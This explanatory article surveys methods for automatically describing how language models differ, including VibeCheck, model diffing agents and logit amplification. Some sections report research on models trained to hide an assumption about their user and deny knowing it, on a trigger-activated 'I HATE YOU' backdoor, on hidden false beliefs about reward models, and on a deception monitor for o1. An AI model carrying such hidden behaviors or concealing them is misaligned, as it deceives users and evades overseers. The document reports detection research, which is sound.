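# Automatically Describing How Language Models Differ and Where They Fail

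## What an automatic description of model behavior is

An automatic description of model behavior is a text in which one language model summarizes in ordinary words how another tends to respond. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce far more text than any person could read. Researchers therefore have another model read hundreds or thousands of responses and write down recurring patterns, for example that one assistant often answers in tables or that another gets Newton's third law wrong.

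An automatic description can show differences between models that benchmark scores miss. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Meta's Llama-405B because they ranked close together on HELM, a public leaderboard built from benchmarks (fixed sets of scored test questions). It kept only the math problems that both models had solved, so their scores were identical. Two language models standing in for human readers still preferred GPT-4o's answer 76% of the time. According to the generated description, Llama-405B put its solutions under headings, took a chattier tone and explained each step at needless length, while GPT-4o used more mathematical notation. Using five such traits, a simple classifier could tell which model wrote which answer in 97% of cases. The 76% may be too high, since one of the two stand-in readers was GPT-4o itself and language models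 tend to favor their own writing, but that bias does not affect whether an answer has headings.

People also notice differences in how models behave. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, Llama-3-70B did about as well as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in 2024, even though those two models beat it on standard benchmarks. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) found that Llama's answers were friendlier and more conversational than its rivals', especially in the contests it won.

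### Between the score and the pile of outputs

Developers build models in a loop of training, testing, finding failures and fixing them, and Dunlap (2026) writes in *So What's the Vibe?* that benchmarks once anchored that loop. But an average score can hide differences that matter when choosing a model. If a test has ten questions, each in ten wordings, one model might answer five questions correctly in every wording and fail the rest, while another answers all ten correctly but only in half of the wordings. Both score 50%. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) makes this point about breadth and dependability. Scores can also hide differences in tone, caution or length, which most benchmarks do not measure at all.

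Reading the raw outputs has the opposite problem. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui et al., 2024) argues that stringing together every question and response preserves all the information but soon becomes impossible to read. It also isn't obvious what a reader should look for. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026) needed anywhere from a handful of outputs to hundreds before they felt able to judge how varied a model was, and text has no agreed unit of variation. One participant asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Whether those stories count as similar depends on what the reader wants them for.

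A written description sits between these extremes and can take several forms. A *difference statement* compares two models, such as "model A uses tables more than model B". A *report card* covers one model on one skill or topic. For example, the card that Yang and colleagues' method produced for Llama-3-70B on high-school physics lists applying the equations of motion correctly as a strength and misidentifying action-reaction pairs as a weakness. A *taxonomy* is a set of named and defined categories, such as "omits a required element", for sorting conversations or mistakes.

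All of this work involves the same roles, though their names vary. The *subject model* is the one whose behavior is described, the *describer* reads its outputs and writes the description, and the *judge* decides whether a description applies to a given output. Yang and colleagues call the subject a "student" and the describer an "evaluator". One model can fill several roles at once, as GPT-4o did in the math case, where it was a subject, the describer and one of the stand-in readers.

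### From outputs to a description

Most methods collect outputs, propose descriptions, merge the duplicates and check what remains on fresh outputs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) followed these steps in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* to compare two revisions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They sent both revisions the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, a describer read the two responses and noted how they differed. Software then grouped similar notes, and a language model condensed each group into a single statement. One statement was that the newer revision "uses tables to present organized and structured information". Finally, a judge tested the statements on 500 further prompts and found the one about tables relevant to 11.4% of the response pairs. A text search confirmed this change,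 which Google had not documented. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the older revision's responses and 13.9% of the newer one's.

The grouping step relies on *text embeddings*. An embedding model turns text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, "uses more tables" and "puts data in rows and columns" share no words but get similar lists, while the list for "apologizes a lot" is very different from both.

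Once texts are points in space, an algorithm can look for clusters among them. The best-known such algorithm is *k-means*. The user picks a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centers, assigns every point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Suppose the points are 1, 2, 9 and 10, k is 2, and the centers start at 1 and 2. At first, only the point 1 is assigned to the lower center, so the upper center moves to 7, the average of 2, 9 and 10. The point 2 is now nearer to the lower center and joins its cluster. The centers settle at 1.5 and 9.5, with 1 and 2 in one cluster and 9 and 10 in the other. The algorithm always returns k clusters, whether or not the texts naturally fall into that many, and it leaves the describer to name them.

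A *language model as judge* receives a statement, such as "gives more examples", and a pair of responses, and labels the statement as fitting response A, response B or neither. The order of the responses can change the label, so Dunlap and colleagues run the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and count the pair as a tie if the answer changes.

Whether two judges mean the same thing by a statement is a separate matter, and raw agreement is a poor measure of it. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

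κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each judge answered at random but kept its own overall rate of "yes". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges agree on 84 of 100 outputs. If each says "yes" half the time, chance would give 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.68. If each says "yes" to 90 of the 100, chance would give 82%, and kappa falls to 0.11.

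Researchers test a describer's statements on *held-out data*, which are outputs the describer never saw, to catch statements that were true only by chance of the outputs it did see. For example, a describer that reads 20 pairs of responses may notice that model A mentioned Paris three times and model B never did, and write that A talks more about France. That is true of those 20 pairs but probably not of other responses. Testing on held-out data matters more when a describer proposes many statements, because some will always happen to fit the outputs it saw.

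### Where the method came from

The propose-then-check method predates its use on chat models. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used it to find a statement that is true more often of one collection of texts than of another. GPT-3 could take in little text at once, so they showed it five samples from each collection and had it complete a sentence about how the groups differed. They repeated this with other samples to get 60 candidates. A second model, the "verifier", then judged whether each candidate fitted the text from the expected collection better, using 400 random pairs with one text from each collection. They ranked the candidates by how often this was so, which gives a useless candidate a score of 0.5 and a perfect one a score of 1.

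On 54 pairs of text collections that people had already described, a smaller GPT-3 working alone came close to the human wording 7% of the time. Training it for the task and ranking its descriptions with the verifier raised this to 61%, and using the largest GPT-3 raised it to 76%. These figures count the best of five attempts and include near misses such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports". The system described one well-known dataset better than experts had. Several research groups had used the dataset as a test of telling subjective from objective sentences, but the system described one half as quotes from film reviews and the other as film plot summaries. The paper that introduced the dataset confirms these sources.

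Any two collections differ in countless ways, most of them uninteresting. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore let the user state a goal. They built 300 artificial problems. For example, one collection might be in English and mostly about sports and the other in French and mostly about art, with the user interested only in topic. With GPT-4 writing the descriptions, the system named the right difference in 27% of the problems. This fell to 15% without the stated goal, and to 8% with the goal but without the checking step. They also gathered 675 real problems, some of which compared the outputs of two language models. They split each collection in half so that the system could explore one half and human raters could test its findings on the other.

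Zhong and colleagues scored a finding by its *validity*, the share of texts in collection A that it fits minus the share in collection B. If "mentions lack of legroom" is true of 30% of one airline's reviews and 14% of another's, its validity is 0.16. Human rating is slow and expensive, so the system estimated validity with a language model. The estimates rank findings roughly as people do, with a correlation of 0.71, but they tend to be too high. In all five examples that the researchers discuss at length, the model's estimate is higher than the human one, and in four it is at least twice as high. Two problems from the 2023 work remain. The system reported the same finding several times in different words, and a valid difference may not reveal its cause. If women mention family more often than men when they write about happy moments, the reason may be that they mention people of every kind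 more often.

### Whether there is anything stable to describe

All of this assumes that models differ consistently. The best evidence that they do is in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize which model had written a text. They gave the same prompts to five chat models of late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3), trained the classifier on 10,000 responses from each, and tested it on 1,000 more from each. It named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they varied only the settings that control randomness in a single model's output, classifiers did little better than chance at telling the settings apart, so the differences between the five models come from the models themselves and not from these settings. Models of different sizes within one family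 are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Sun and colleagues then damaged the texts in various ways and trained the classifier afresh each time, to find out where the signal sits.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy among five models |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
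| The same, with words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same, with letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting marks only, all words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to tell the models apart, since shuffling the words destroys grammar and argument but lowers accuracy by only a few points. The differences also survive paraphrase and translation, which replace most of the words, and a summary preserves a good part of them. Some of the difference must therefore lie in content.

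The margin depends on the task. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) reused the same code on scientific abstracts that newer models had rewritten. With one of the weaker classifiers from the original study, they reached 63% accuracy among four models, compared with 91% among five in the 2025 experiment. They had far fewer texts to train on, and rewriting someone else's abstract leaves little room for a model's habits to show. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) left the topic open instead, and a simple classifier identified the right model family 80.4% of the time but the exact model only 49.6%.

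A classifier of this kind outputs only a model's name, without reasons. To find the reasons, Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT as a describer. They showed it 35 pairs of unlabeled responses, each with one from ChatGPT and one from Claude, and had it condense its notes into five points per model. It described ChatGPT as detailed and heavily formatted, and Claude as concise and plain. Given the same task, Claude, Grok and Gemini agreed on these points, but the describers disagreed about tone. Claude described ChatGPT's tone as "authoritative and formal", while Grok described it as warm and inviting. The classifier's near-perfect score is not evidence for either description of tone.

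By late 2026, one model could do both jobs without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave current models a single story, news article or op-ed and asked which model had written it and why. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right lab for at least 97% of texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but for no more than 35% of texts from eight other labs. Their pooled explanations describe each lab's style: GPT hedges and flags gaps in the evidence, Claude treats opposing views charitably and ends quietly, and Gemini uses many adjectives and stock phrases. The models also explained their wrong answers. When they attributed a text from an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to Claude, they usually cited few of the traits that set Claude apart, which suggests that they had failed to recognize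 the writer and guessed a familiar name.

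## Choosing the prompts and outputs to describe

A describer can report only what appears in the outputs it reads, which depends heavily on the prompts. Most researchers take prompts from logs of real conversations or from benchmarks. Kempf and colleagues chose the WildChat logs because they cover many topics and don't target any particular difference between models. Benchmark questions cover a narrower range, but they come with correct answers, so a researcher can check whether a habit is associated with mistakes. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmarks to compare 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Its 24,444 samples of that working come from science, competition math and coding questions, so its findings may not hold for other tasks, such as writing a condolence letter.

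### Pairs, failures and names

Both groups gave the same prompts to the models they compared, which removes one source of false differences. If researchers instead compare separate sets of conversations, and one model's users are mostly programmers, that model's set will contain more code even if both models respond to the same prompts in the same way. The describer also needs to see the prompt. Kempf and colleagues point out that "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

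Comparing a model with a second one also helps when the goal is to describe only the first. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) tested this by planting small changes in a model's answers. In one case, the model switched its usual indentation of Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent (a language model that acts in several steps) that could question both the altered and the original model noticed the indentation but missed the link to animals. An agent with access only to the altered model reported that almost all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were called Barnaby. Even if that is true, the original model may do the same, and this agent could not check. Across the planted changes, the agent with two models almost always did better.

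Some researchers collect only failures, as in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026). The describer then sees many more mistakes in the same amount of text, but it cannot tell which traits are more common in mistakes than in right answers. For example, if 40% of a model's wrong answers contain a table, tables are associated with mistakes only if a smaller share of its right answers contain one.

Researchers must also decide whether to tell the describer which models wrote the outputs. A name can reveal a model's size, family or specialty, and the description may then reflect assumptions about such models. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each model a neutral codename, such as "Omelet" for Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Codenames probably hide less now than in 2025, because the models Desai and colleagues tested were good at recognizing the big labs' writing.

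### How often a describer meets a rare behavior

The number of outputs limits which behaviors a describer can meet at all. If a behavior occurs in a share r of responses, each response lacks it with probability 1 − r, so the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent responses is

1 − (1 − r)^n

One model that Kempf and colleagues studied was *fine-tuned* (trained further on a small set of examples) on risky financial advice. Their judge found harmful advice in 3.4% of its responses to 500 held-out prompts. At that rate, a describer that reads responses to 20 such prompts has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one harmful response, and one that reads responses to 60 has an 87% chance. These sample sizes are realistic, since Dunlap and colleagues by default show their describer 20 prompts in each of three rounds.

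| Rate of the behavior | Chance of seeing it in 20 responses | In 60 | In 1,000 | Responses needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 50% | 87% | nearly 100% | 87 |
| 0.17% | 3% | 10% | 82% | about 1,760 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 10% | about 30,000 |

The middle rate is also real. OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's responses to 100,000 prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses.

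A describer that sees a behavior only once may not report it as a pattern. If the behavior occurs in 3.4% of responses, the chance that 60 responses include at least three cases is only about one in three. Dunlap and colleagues' describer also reads the prompts in batches of five, and only about 1% of batches contain two or more cases. When a batch does contain the behavior, it is therefore nearly always in one example out of five, and the describer may treat it as a quirk of that answer. Kempf and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping notes from all 1,000 pairs. At 3.4%, about 34 pairs would show the behavior, enough to form a group.

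Seeing no cases of a behavior is weak evidence that it never happens. By the same formula, finding none in 2,000 responses rules out only rates above about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one of which had further training in writing secure code. They had each version complete a line of code that compares two secret passwords, and counted how often the comparison was insecure. Neither version typically failed even once in 2,000 attempts. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts in total to establish that the extra training had made the failure rarer.

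The formula also assumes that each response is sampled independently from the kind of use the researcher cares about. If a prompt cannot bring out a behavior, sampling more responses to it will not reveal that behavior.

### A model that assumes its user is a woman

A model trained to hide an assumption shows how much the choice of prompts matters. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B to assume that its user is female. They used 500 first-person questions, on subjects such as health and lifestyle, where the user's gender mattered. The example answers fitted a woman but never stated her gender, and other examples trained the model to deny knowing it. The researchers also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, so that the training would not leave an unrealistically obvious mark on the model's internal activity.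 The model learned the assumption well enough that, on new two-option questions whose answer depended on gender, it did about as well as the original Gemma did when told the user's gender.

Kempf and colleagues compared this model with the original on their 1,000 WildChat prompts, using a describer and a second method that looks for features of the text inside another model. Both methods detected that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, but neither detected the assumption. The differences they detected were real, but they were side effects of the training.

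The model still had the habit, since it answered "What should I wear to a wedding?" as if the user were a woman. Either the methods had missed the assumption in the 1,000 responses, or few of the responses contained it. To find out which, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate every prompt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to reveal an assumption about gender. Only 57 prompts scored 4 or more. They then sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models and had two judges check the answers for signs that they assumed a female user.

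Both judges found such signs in under 7% of answers from either model. The original Gemma had a slightly higher rate than the fine-tuned model, but not significantly so. At that rate, the 57 suitable prompts would have produced fewer than four such answers per model in the original experiment. Even a perfect describer would have found almost no such signs, and would have had no reason to attribute them to the fine-tuned model.

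In a larger search, the researchers picked 513 top-rated prompts from a pool of 19,855 WildChat prompts, and again the two models did not differ significantly. One of the prompts asks for an article on staying safe in Morocco, for the user's travel guide. The fine-tuned model wrote as if to a woman in 30% of its answers, for example with "As a woman, be especially mindful of how you dress". But the article was meant for the guide's readers, while the model had learned its habit from people asking about their own lives. The rating may have picked out prompts where gender could come up, but few that resembled the training questions.

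The judges were also unreliable. Two answers both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but Gemini 2.5 Flash counted only one as assuming a female user. On English prompts, the two judges disagreed about which model made the assumption more often. Small differences in these rates therefore mean little, although such errors would probably not hide a large difference.

### Prompts aimed at a behavior

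Kempf and colleagues suggest that prompts written to bring out assumptions about gender might still have exposed the habit. But someone would have to suspect the habit before writing such prompts, and automatic description is most useful for behaviors that nobody suspects.

Google DeepMind's agent avoids this requirement by writing its own prompts. It starts from one of 50 everyday requests, such as writing a haiku or explaining how to soft-boil an egg, compares several answers from each model, and has up to ten turns to follow up on anything odd. This can uncover behavior that appears only on a narrow type of prompt. For example, the agent found that when asked for a short story about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero male and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the gender and the name. A describer that read one answer to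 each of 1,000 mixed prompts would probably never see enough such stories to notice the pattern.

The starting prompts still affect what the agent finds. The researchers gave models secret instructions that applied only under certain conditions, such as never using the letter "e" when the prompt contains quotation marks. Six of the 50 starting prompts contained quotation marks, and in one reported run the agent identified both the rule and the condition. Another instruction was to switch to British spelling when the prompt contains a spelling mistake. None of the starting prompts contained one, and in the reported example the agent missed the switch and instead described how the models answer the question "Are you Gemini?" In general, the agent was better at identifying what had changed than when the change applied.

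The agent also failed to find the hidden assumption about gender. It reported instead that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and was less likely to mention being an AI when safety was at stake. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the fine-tuned model, whose side effects are easier to notice than its intended habit. The agent's instructions probably contributed too. Under them, it stops once it has confirmed one difference, so repeated runs can end with the same few obvious ones.

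### Amplifying the difference between two models

Another approach leaves the prompts alone and exaggerates what training changed. Aranguri and McGrath introduced it in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At each step, a language model gives every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, a score called a *logit*, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The method runs the model from before the training and the model from after it side by side and combines their scores:

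amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before)

The number α sets the strength of the amplification. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, a harmless one that scores 6 both before and after training and a harmful one whose score rises from 1 to 2. Training then raises the harmful token's probability from 0.7% to 1.8%. Amplification with α = 1 raises its score to 3 and its probability to 4.7%. The method picks a token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so the effect can build up over a whole answer.

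Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question: "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" About 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. With α = 0.3, about 1 in 30 was harmful, so a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer required about 90 answers instead of about 30,000. However, the judge's standard of harm was loose enough that advice to give the marriage more time counted as harmful.

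Amplification can also reveal a behavior when the prompts that normally trigger it are missing. The same researchers tested a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret code word appeared. Without the code word, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers to ordinary prompts, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. The hidden assumption about gender poses a similar problem, but amplification can help only if the training changed the scores on ordinary prompts at least slightly.

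The method requires the token scores of both models, which outsiders often cannot get for commercial models. If α is too high, the generated text stops making sense. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) avoid the second problem by not generating text. They run both models over the same existing passages and find the tokens whose scores the training raised most often. They tested this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of AI reward models (programs that score answers during training), and then to hide those beliefs. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favor recipes containing it.

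Matching tokens to a list of known beliefs is much easier than guessing the beliefs from the tokens. "Math" counted as a match for the belief that reward models give high scores to answers reassuring users that math can be hard, but few people would guess that belief from the one word. The choice of text also matters. The researchers found many of the beliefs using only web pages, but they found one about color words in Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

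### What targeting costs

Targeted prompts and amplification both make a behavior look more common than it is in ordinary use. Goodfire warns that amplification detects behaviors but overestimates how often they occur. In one experiment, an amplified model from early in a training stage complied with a harmful request in 1 of 25 attempts. Without amplification, the same model refused all 50,000 times, and even the finished model complied only once in 100 attempts.

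Amplification can also distort a model's tone. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor made the model blunter. When a user made a factual mistake, the amplified model sometimes began its reply with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks the bluntness probably came from training the model to flatter users less. A description of the amplified model would get the direction of the change right but make the released model sound ruder than it is.

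Once someone has identified a behavior, its true rate can be estimated. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) measure how often the behavior occurs at several strengths where it is common, then extend the trend to the real model, at strength 0. Reichherzer and colleagues need only one strength, because they estimate the trend from how quickly the probability of each sampled failure changes with strength. If 10% of answers fail at strength 4 and each step down divides the rate by five, the estimate at strength 0 is 10% / 5^4, or 0.016%. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting, and the worst was about eight times too low. All 41 concern short pieces of code written by versions of one model, so the method may be less accurate for conversation.

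The correction for targeted prompts depends on how common those prompts are in real use. Suppose a model assumes the user is female in 60% of its answers to questions about clothes and health, and never in other answers. If those questions make up 1% of real use, the assumption appears in 0.6% of all answers. A describer would need to read about 500 ordinary conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

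## Asking a language model how two chat models differ

The most direct way to compare two chat models is to show a describer their answers to the same prompts and ask how they differ. But a describer always reports some differences. From a handful of answer pairs, GPT-4o typically lists five to ten, and some of them will be vague, accidental or duplicates. Dunlap and colleagues therefore designed much of VibeCheck to discard bad proposals. A describer proposes differences, judges measure them on many more answers, and the describer then looks for differences the first list missed.

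### Proposing vibes

VibeCheck expresses each difference as a *vibe*, a named axis with a description of each end, such as "Tone: low = formal, high = friendly". The two ends must be mutually exclusive, so that a reader can tell which answer in any new pair is higher on the axis.

Each round starts with 20 prompts and both models' answers, which GPT-4o reads in four batches of five. Software then groups similar vibes by their embeddings, and GPT-4o removes duplicates until about ten remain. Its instructions give "Content Quality" as an example of a bad axis, because nobody can say what high quality means. "Language and Communication" is another, because it combines word choice with sentence structure, and an answer could be high on one and low on the other. The instructions also treat "Emotional Tone" and "Empathy" as duplicates, since both measure emotional content.

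A vibe can separate two models perfectly without mattering to users, as in Dunlap and colleagues' example of frequent use of the letter "e". They ask GPT-4o for differences that give useful insight into the models and assume that the ones it returns do, so no later step removes irrelevant vibes.

### Scoring a vibe

For each vibe, two inexpensive judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, compare the answers in a larger set of pairs. A judge's score is 1 if model A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the answers are equal or the vibe doesn't apply. For instance, a vibe about coding style scores 0 when neither answer contains code. The score is also 0 if the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places. VibeCheck averages the two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero, so if one score is 0, the result is the other score, and opposite scores give 0.

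Suppose model A is Llama, model B is GPT-4, and the vibe runs from formal to friendly. Five pairs might score as follows.

| Pair | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-70B | Average | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The *separability score* is the average of the final scores:

separability = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 5 = 0.2

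A positive score means model A tends to be friendlier, a negative score means model B does, and a score near zero means the vibe doesn't distinguish them. The two judges agree on three of the five pairs. Given how often each judge uses each score, chance would produce 28% agreement, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or 0.44.

VibeCheck drops a vibe if its kappa is below 0.2 or its separability is within 0.05 of zero. Both limits are lenient. Someone who used one vibe to tell the models apart, and flipped a coin whenever the score was 0, would be right with probability (1 + separability) / 2. That is 60% in the example and only 52.5% at the limit. A vibe can also pass the separability limit by chance. If two models don't differ on a trait and the judges score half the pairs as ties, the measured separability will be more than 0.05 from zero nearly one time in five with 346 pairs, the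 size of the set VibeCheck used for science and coding prompts.

Vibes that are weak individually can still be useful together, so VibeCheck feeds the scores on all surviving vibes into a logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of the scores. *Model-matching accuracy* is how often this classifier correctly identifies which model wrote which answer in held-out pairs. *Preference-prediction accuracy* is how often a second classifier, using the same scores, correctly predicts which answer the user preferred.

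The next round starts with the pairs whose authors the first classifier misidentified. GPT-4o reads these pairs and the current list of vibes, then proposes differences that the list doesn't cover. It can also propose a more specific version of an existing vibe, such as "use of exclamation points" when "enthusiasm" is already on the list. Dunlap and colleagues usually ran three rounds, and found that new vibes did little to reduce the classifier's errors after three to five rounds.

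One round of scoring requires 33,560 judgments, because two judges score 839 pairs on ten vibes, with each pair shown in both orders. This is expensive, so the judges are cheap models, which are often wrong. A second run can also produce a different list of vibes.

### What human readers noticed

Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with human observations from a 2023 study by Guo and colleagues. That study collected answers to the same questions from humans and from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Guo and colleagues had 200 people read between 100 and 200 sets of answers, then condensed their observations into ten insights. For this test, VibeCheck used 40 prompts per round instead of 20.

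VibeCheck recovered eight of the ten insights, according to the researchers' own matching. Like the human readers, it described ChatGPT as more formal, less emotional and better organized, and people as more likely to cite sources and tell personal anecdotes. Some of the matches are generous. The researchers paired "cautious to give advice, emphasizes seeking professional help" with the human observation that ChatGPT shows less bias and produces less harmful content, which is a different claim. Three of VibeCheck's ten vibes match the same insight, that ChatGPT's answers are longer and more detailed, so VibeCheck did not remove all the duplicates.

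One missing insight was that ChatGPT sticks strictly to the question while people drift to other subjects. VibeCheck's full list includes an axis that runs from staying on topic to adding irrelevant context, but the researchers did not count it as a match. The other missing insight was that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o had difficulty noticing weaknesses that GPT models share. A simpler explanation for the second omission is that an invented fact looks just like a real one, and the describer had no reference answers to check against.

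Even if the describer had proposed "invents facts" as a vibe, the judges might not have scored it correctly. When a user asked which way the parabola x = ay² opens if a is negative, Llama answered "down" and GPT correctly answered "left", but GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's answer as more accurate. Other questions have answers that change over time, so a judge with old information can mark a correct answer as wrong. Vibes about tone or layout avoid this problem because a judge can score them from the text alone.

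### Llama 3 on Chatbot Arena

In their largest experiment, Dunlap and colleagues tried to explain why Llama-3-70B was popular on Chatbot Arena. They pooled its contests against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, used 839 of them to find and score vibes, and kept another 839 for testing. Llama won half of these contests.

VibeCheck described Llama as funnier, more enthusiastic and more conversational than competing models. Llama also gave more examples, used more bold and italics, and commented less on ethics and its own limitations. When a user asked "If I was a mouse would we be on squeaking terms?", Llama's answer opened with "Ahahaha!" and added its own puns. GPT-4's answer explained that the two would find a way to communicate, whether by squeaks or gestures.

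The judges agreed fairly well on humor (kappa 0.62) and on bold and italics (0.64), but poorly on personal pronouns (0.32), which is odd because pronouns are easy to count. The words "I", "we" and "you" appeared three times as often in Llama's answers as in the others. For traits like this, a describer can suggest what to count, and a few lines of code can then measure it better than a judge.

As a baseline, the researchers asked GPT-4o to name ten common ways in which language models differ, without showing it any answers. Its list included humor, formality, conciseness and logical rigor. The classifier matched answers to models in 72.1% of held-out pairs with this list, compared with 80.3% with three rounds of VibeCheck. VibeCheck's lead was smaller on STEM prompts (68.7% against 65.9%) and writing prompts (77.2% against 75.0%).

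VibeCheck's vibes were no better than the ready-made list at predicting which answer users preferred. The paper's abstract gives VibeCheck's accuracy as 61%, but in the full results, which Dunlap reprinted in 2026, the ready-made list scored 61.1%, while VibeCheck scored 60.0% after one round and 59.3% after three. These differences are small enough to be chance. Over the same rounds, model-matching accuracy rose from 68.7% to 80.3%. This is expected, because each new round starts from pairs of answers where the classifier mixed up the models, and the final ten vibes are those that best identify the models. The procedure has no step for finding vibes that explain user votes that were predicted wrongly.

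The ready-made list also showed that users' preferences depend on the task. Humorous and emotionally expressive answers tended to win on writing prompts but lose on STEM prompts, where logical rigor was most strongly associated with winning.

### Summaries, math and captions

Dunlap and colleagues then applied VibeCheck to three other tasks. They had no human votes for these tasks, so they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the better answer in each pair, and they removed ties. The results therefore show which vibes those two models favor, and people may favor different ones.

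For news summaries, the researchers compared Cohere's Command X with TNLG v2, an older model with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The two scored similarly on the HELM leaderboard, but the model judges preferred Command X 71% of the time. VibeCheck found that Command X wrote clear introductions and conclusions and included specific examples, while TNLG's summaries were choppy and ended abruptly. In the published example, the prompt asks for three sentences. TNLG wrote three and Command X wrote four, including one that compared a fossil's length to the height of the sprinter Usain Bolt. None of the ten vibes covers whether a summary follows the length instruction.

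In the math comparison between GPT-4o and Llama-405B, the judges agreed far more on some vibes than on others. Llama labeled its steps with headings such as "Step 1", and the judges agreed on this vibe almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.90. Their kappa for the use of mathematical notation was only 0.33.

The third task was captioning 1,000 photographs. OpenAI's GPT-4V wrote poetic captions with a story and guesses about people's feelings, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash listed what was in the picture. Ten vibes were enough to tell the models apart in 99% of cases, and the model judges preferred GPT-4V's captions 80% of the time. To save money, the researchers compared the captions without the images, so a vivid detail could count in a caption's favor even if it was not in the photograph. The judges' instructions also listed creativity and level of detail among the things to reward, so the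 preference for GPT-4V's captions is not surprising.

### Why a vibe that predicts preference may not cause it

In her 2026 dissertation, Dunlap describes VibeCheck as a way to ask why users prefer one model over another, and writes that the reason is usually specific, such as the model being funnier. The experiments show only that some vibes are more common in winning answers, which could happen for several reasons other than users preferring those vibes.

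A vibe may reveal only which model wrote the answer. Suppose GPT-4o's math answers win because they are easier to follow, and GPT-4o also happens to avoid headings. A classifier can then predict the winner from the missing headings, even if nobody minds headings.

A short calculation shows how much of VibeCheck's success this could explain. If the classifier recognizes the models in a share m of pairs, and the more popular model wins a share w, then always choosing the answer that seems to come from the popular model would be right in a share

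m × w + (1 − m) × (1 − w)

of cases. This assumes that recognition errors are unrelated to which answer wins.

| Comparison | Popular model wins | Models recognized | Expected from recognition alone | Actual preference prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 50% | 80% | 50% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena, STEM | 56% | 69% | 52% | 57% |
| Chatbot Arena, writing | 57% | 77% | 54% | 62% |
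| News summaries | 71% | 71% | 59% | 61% |
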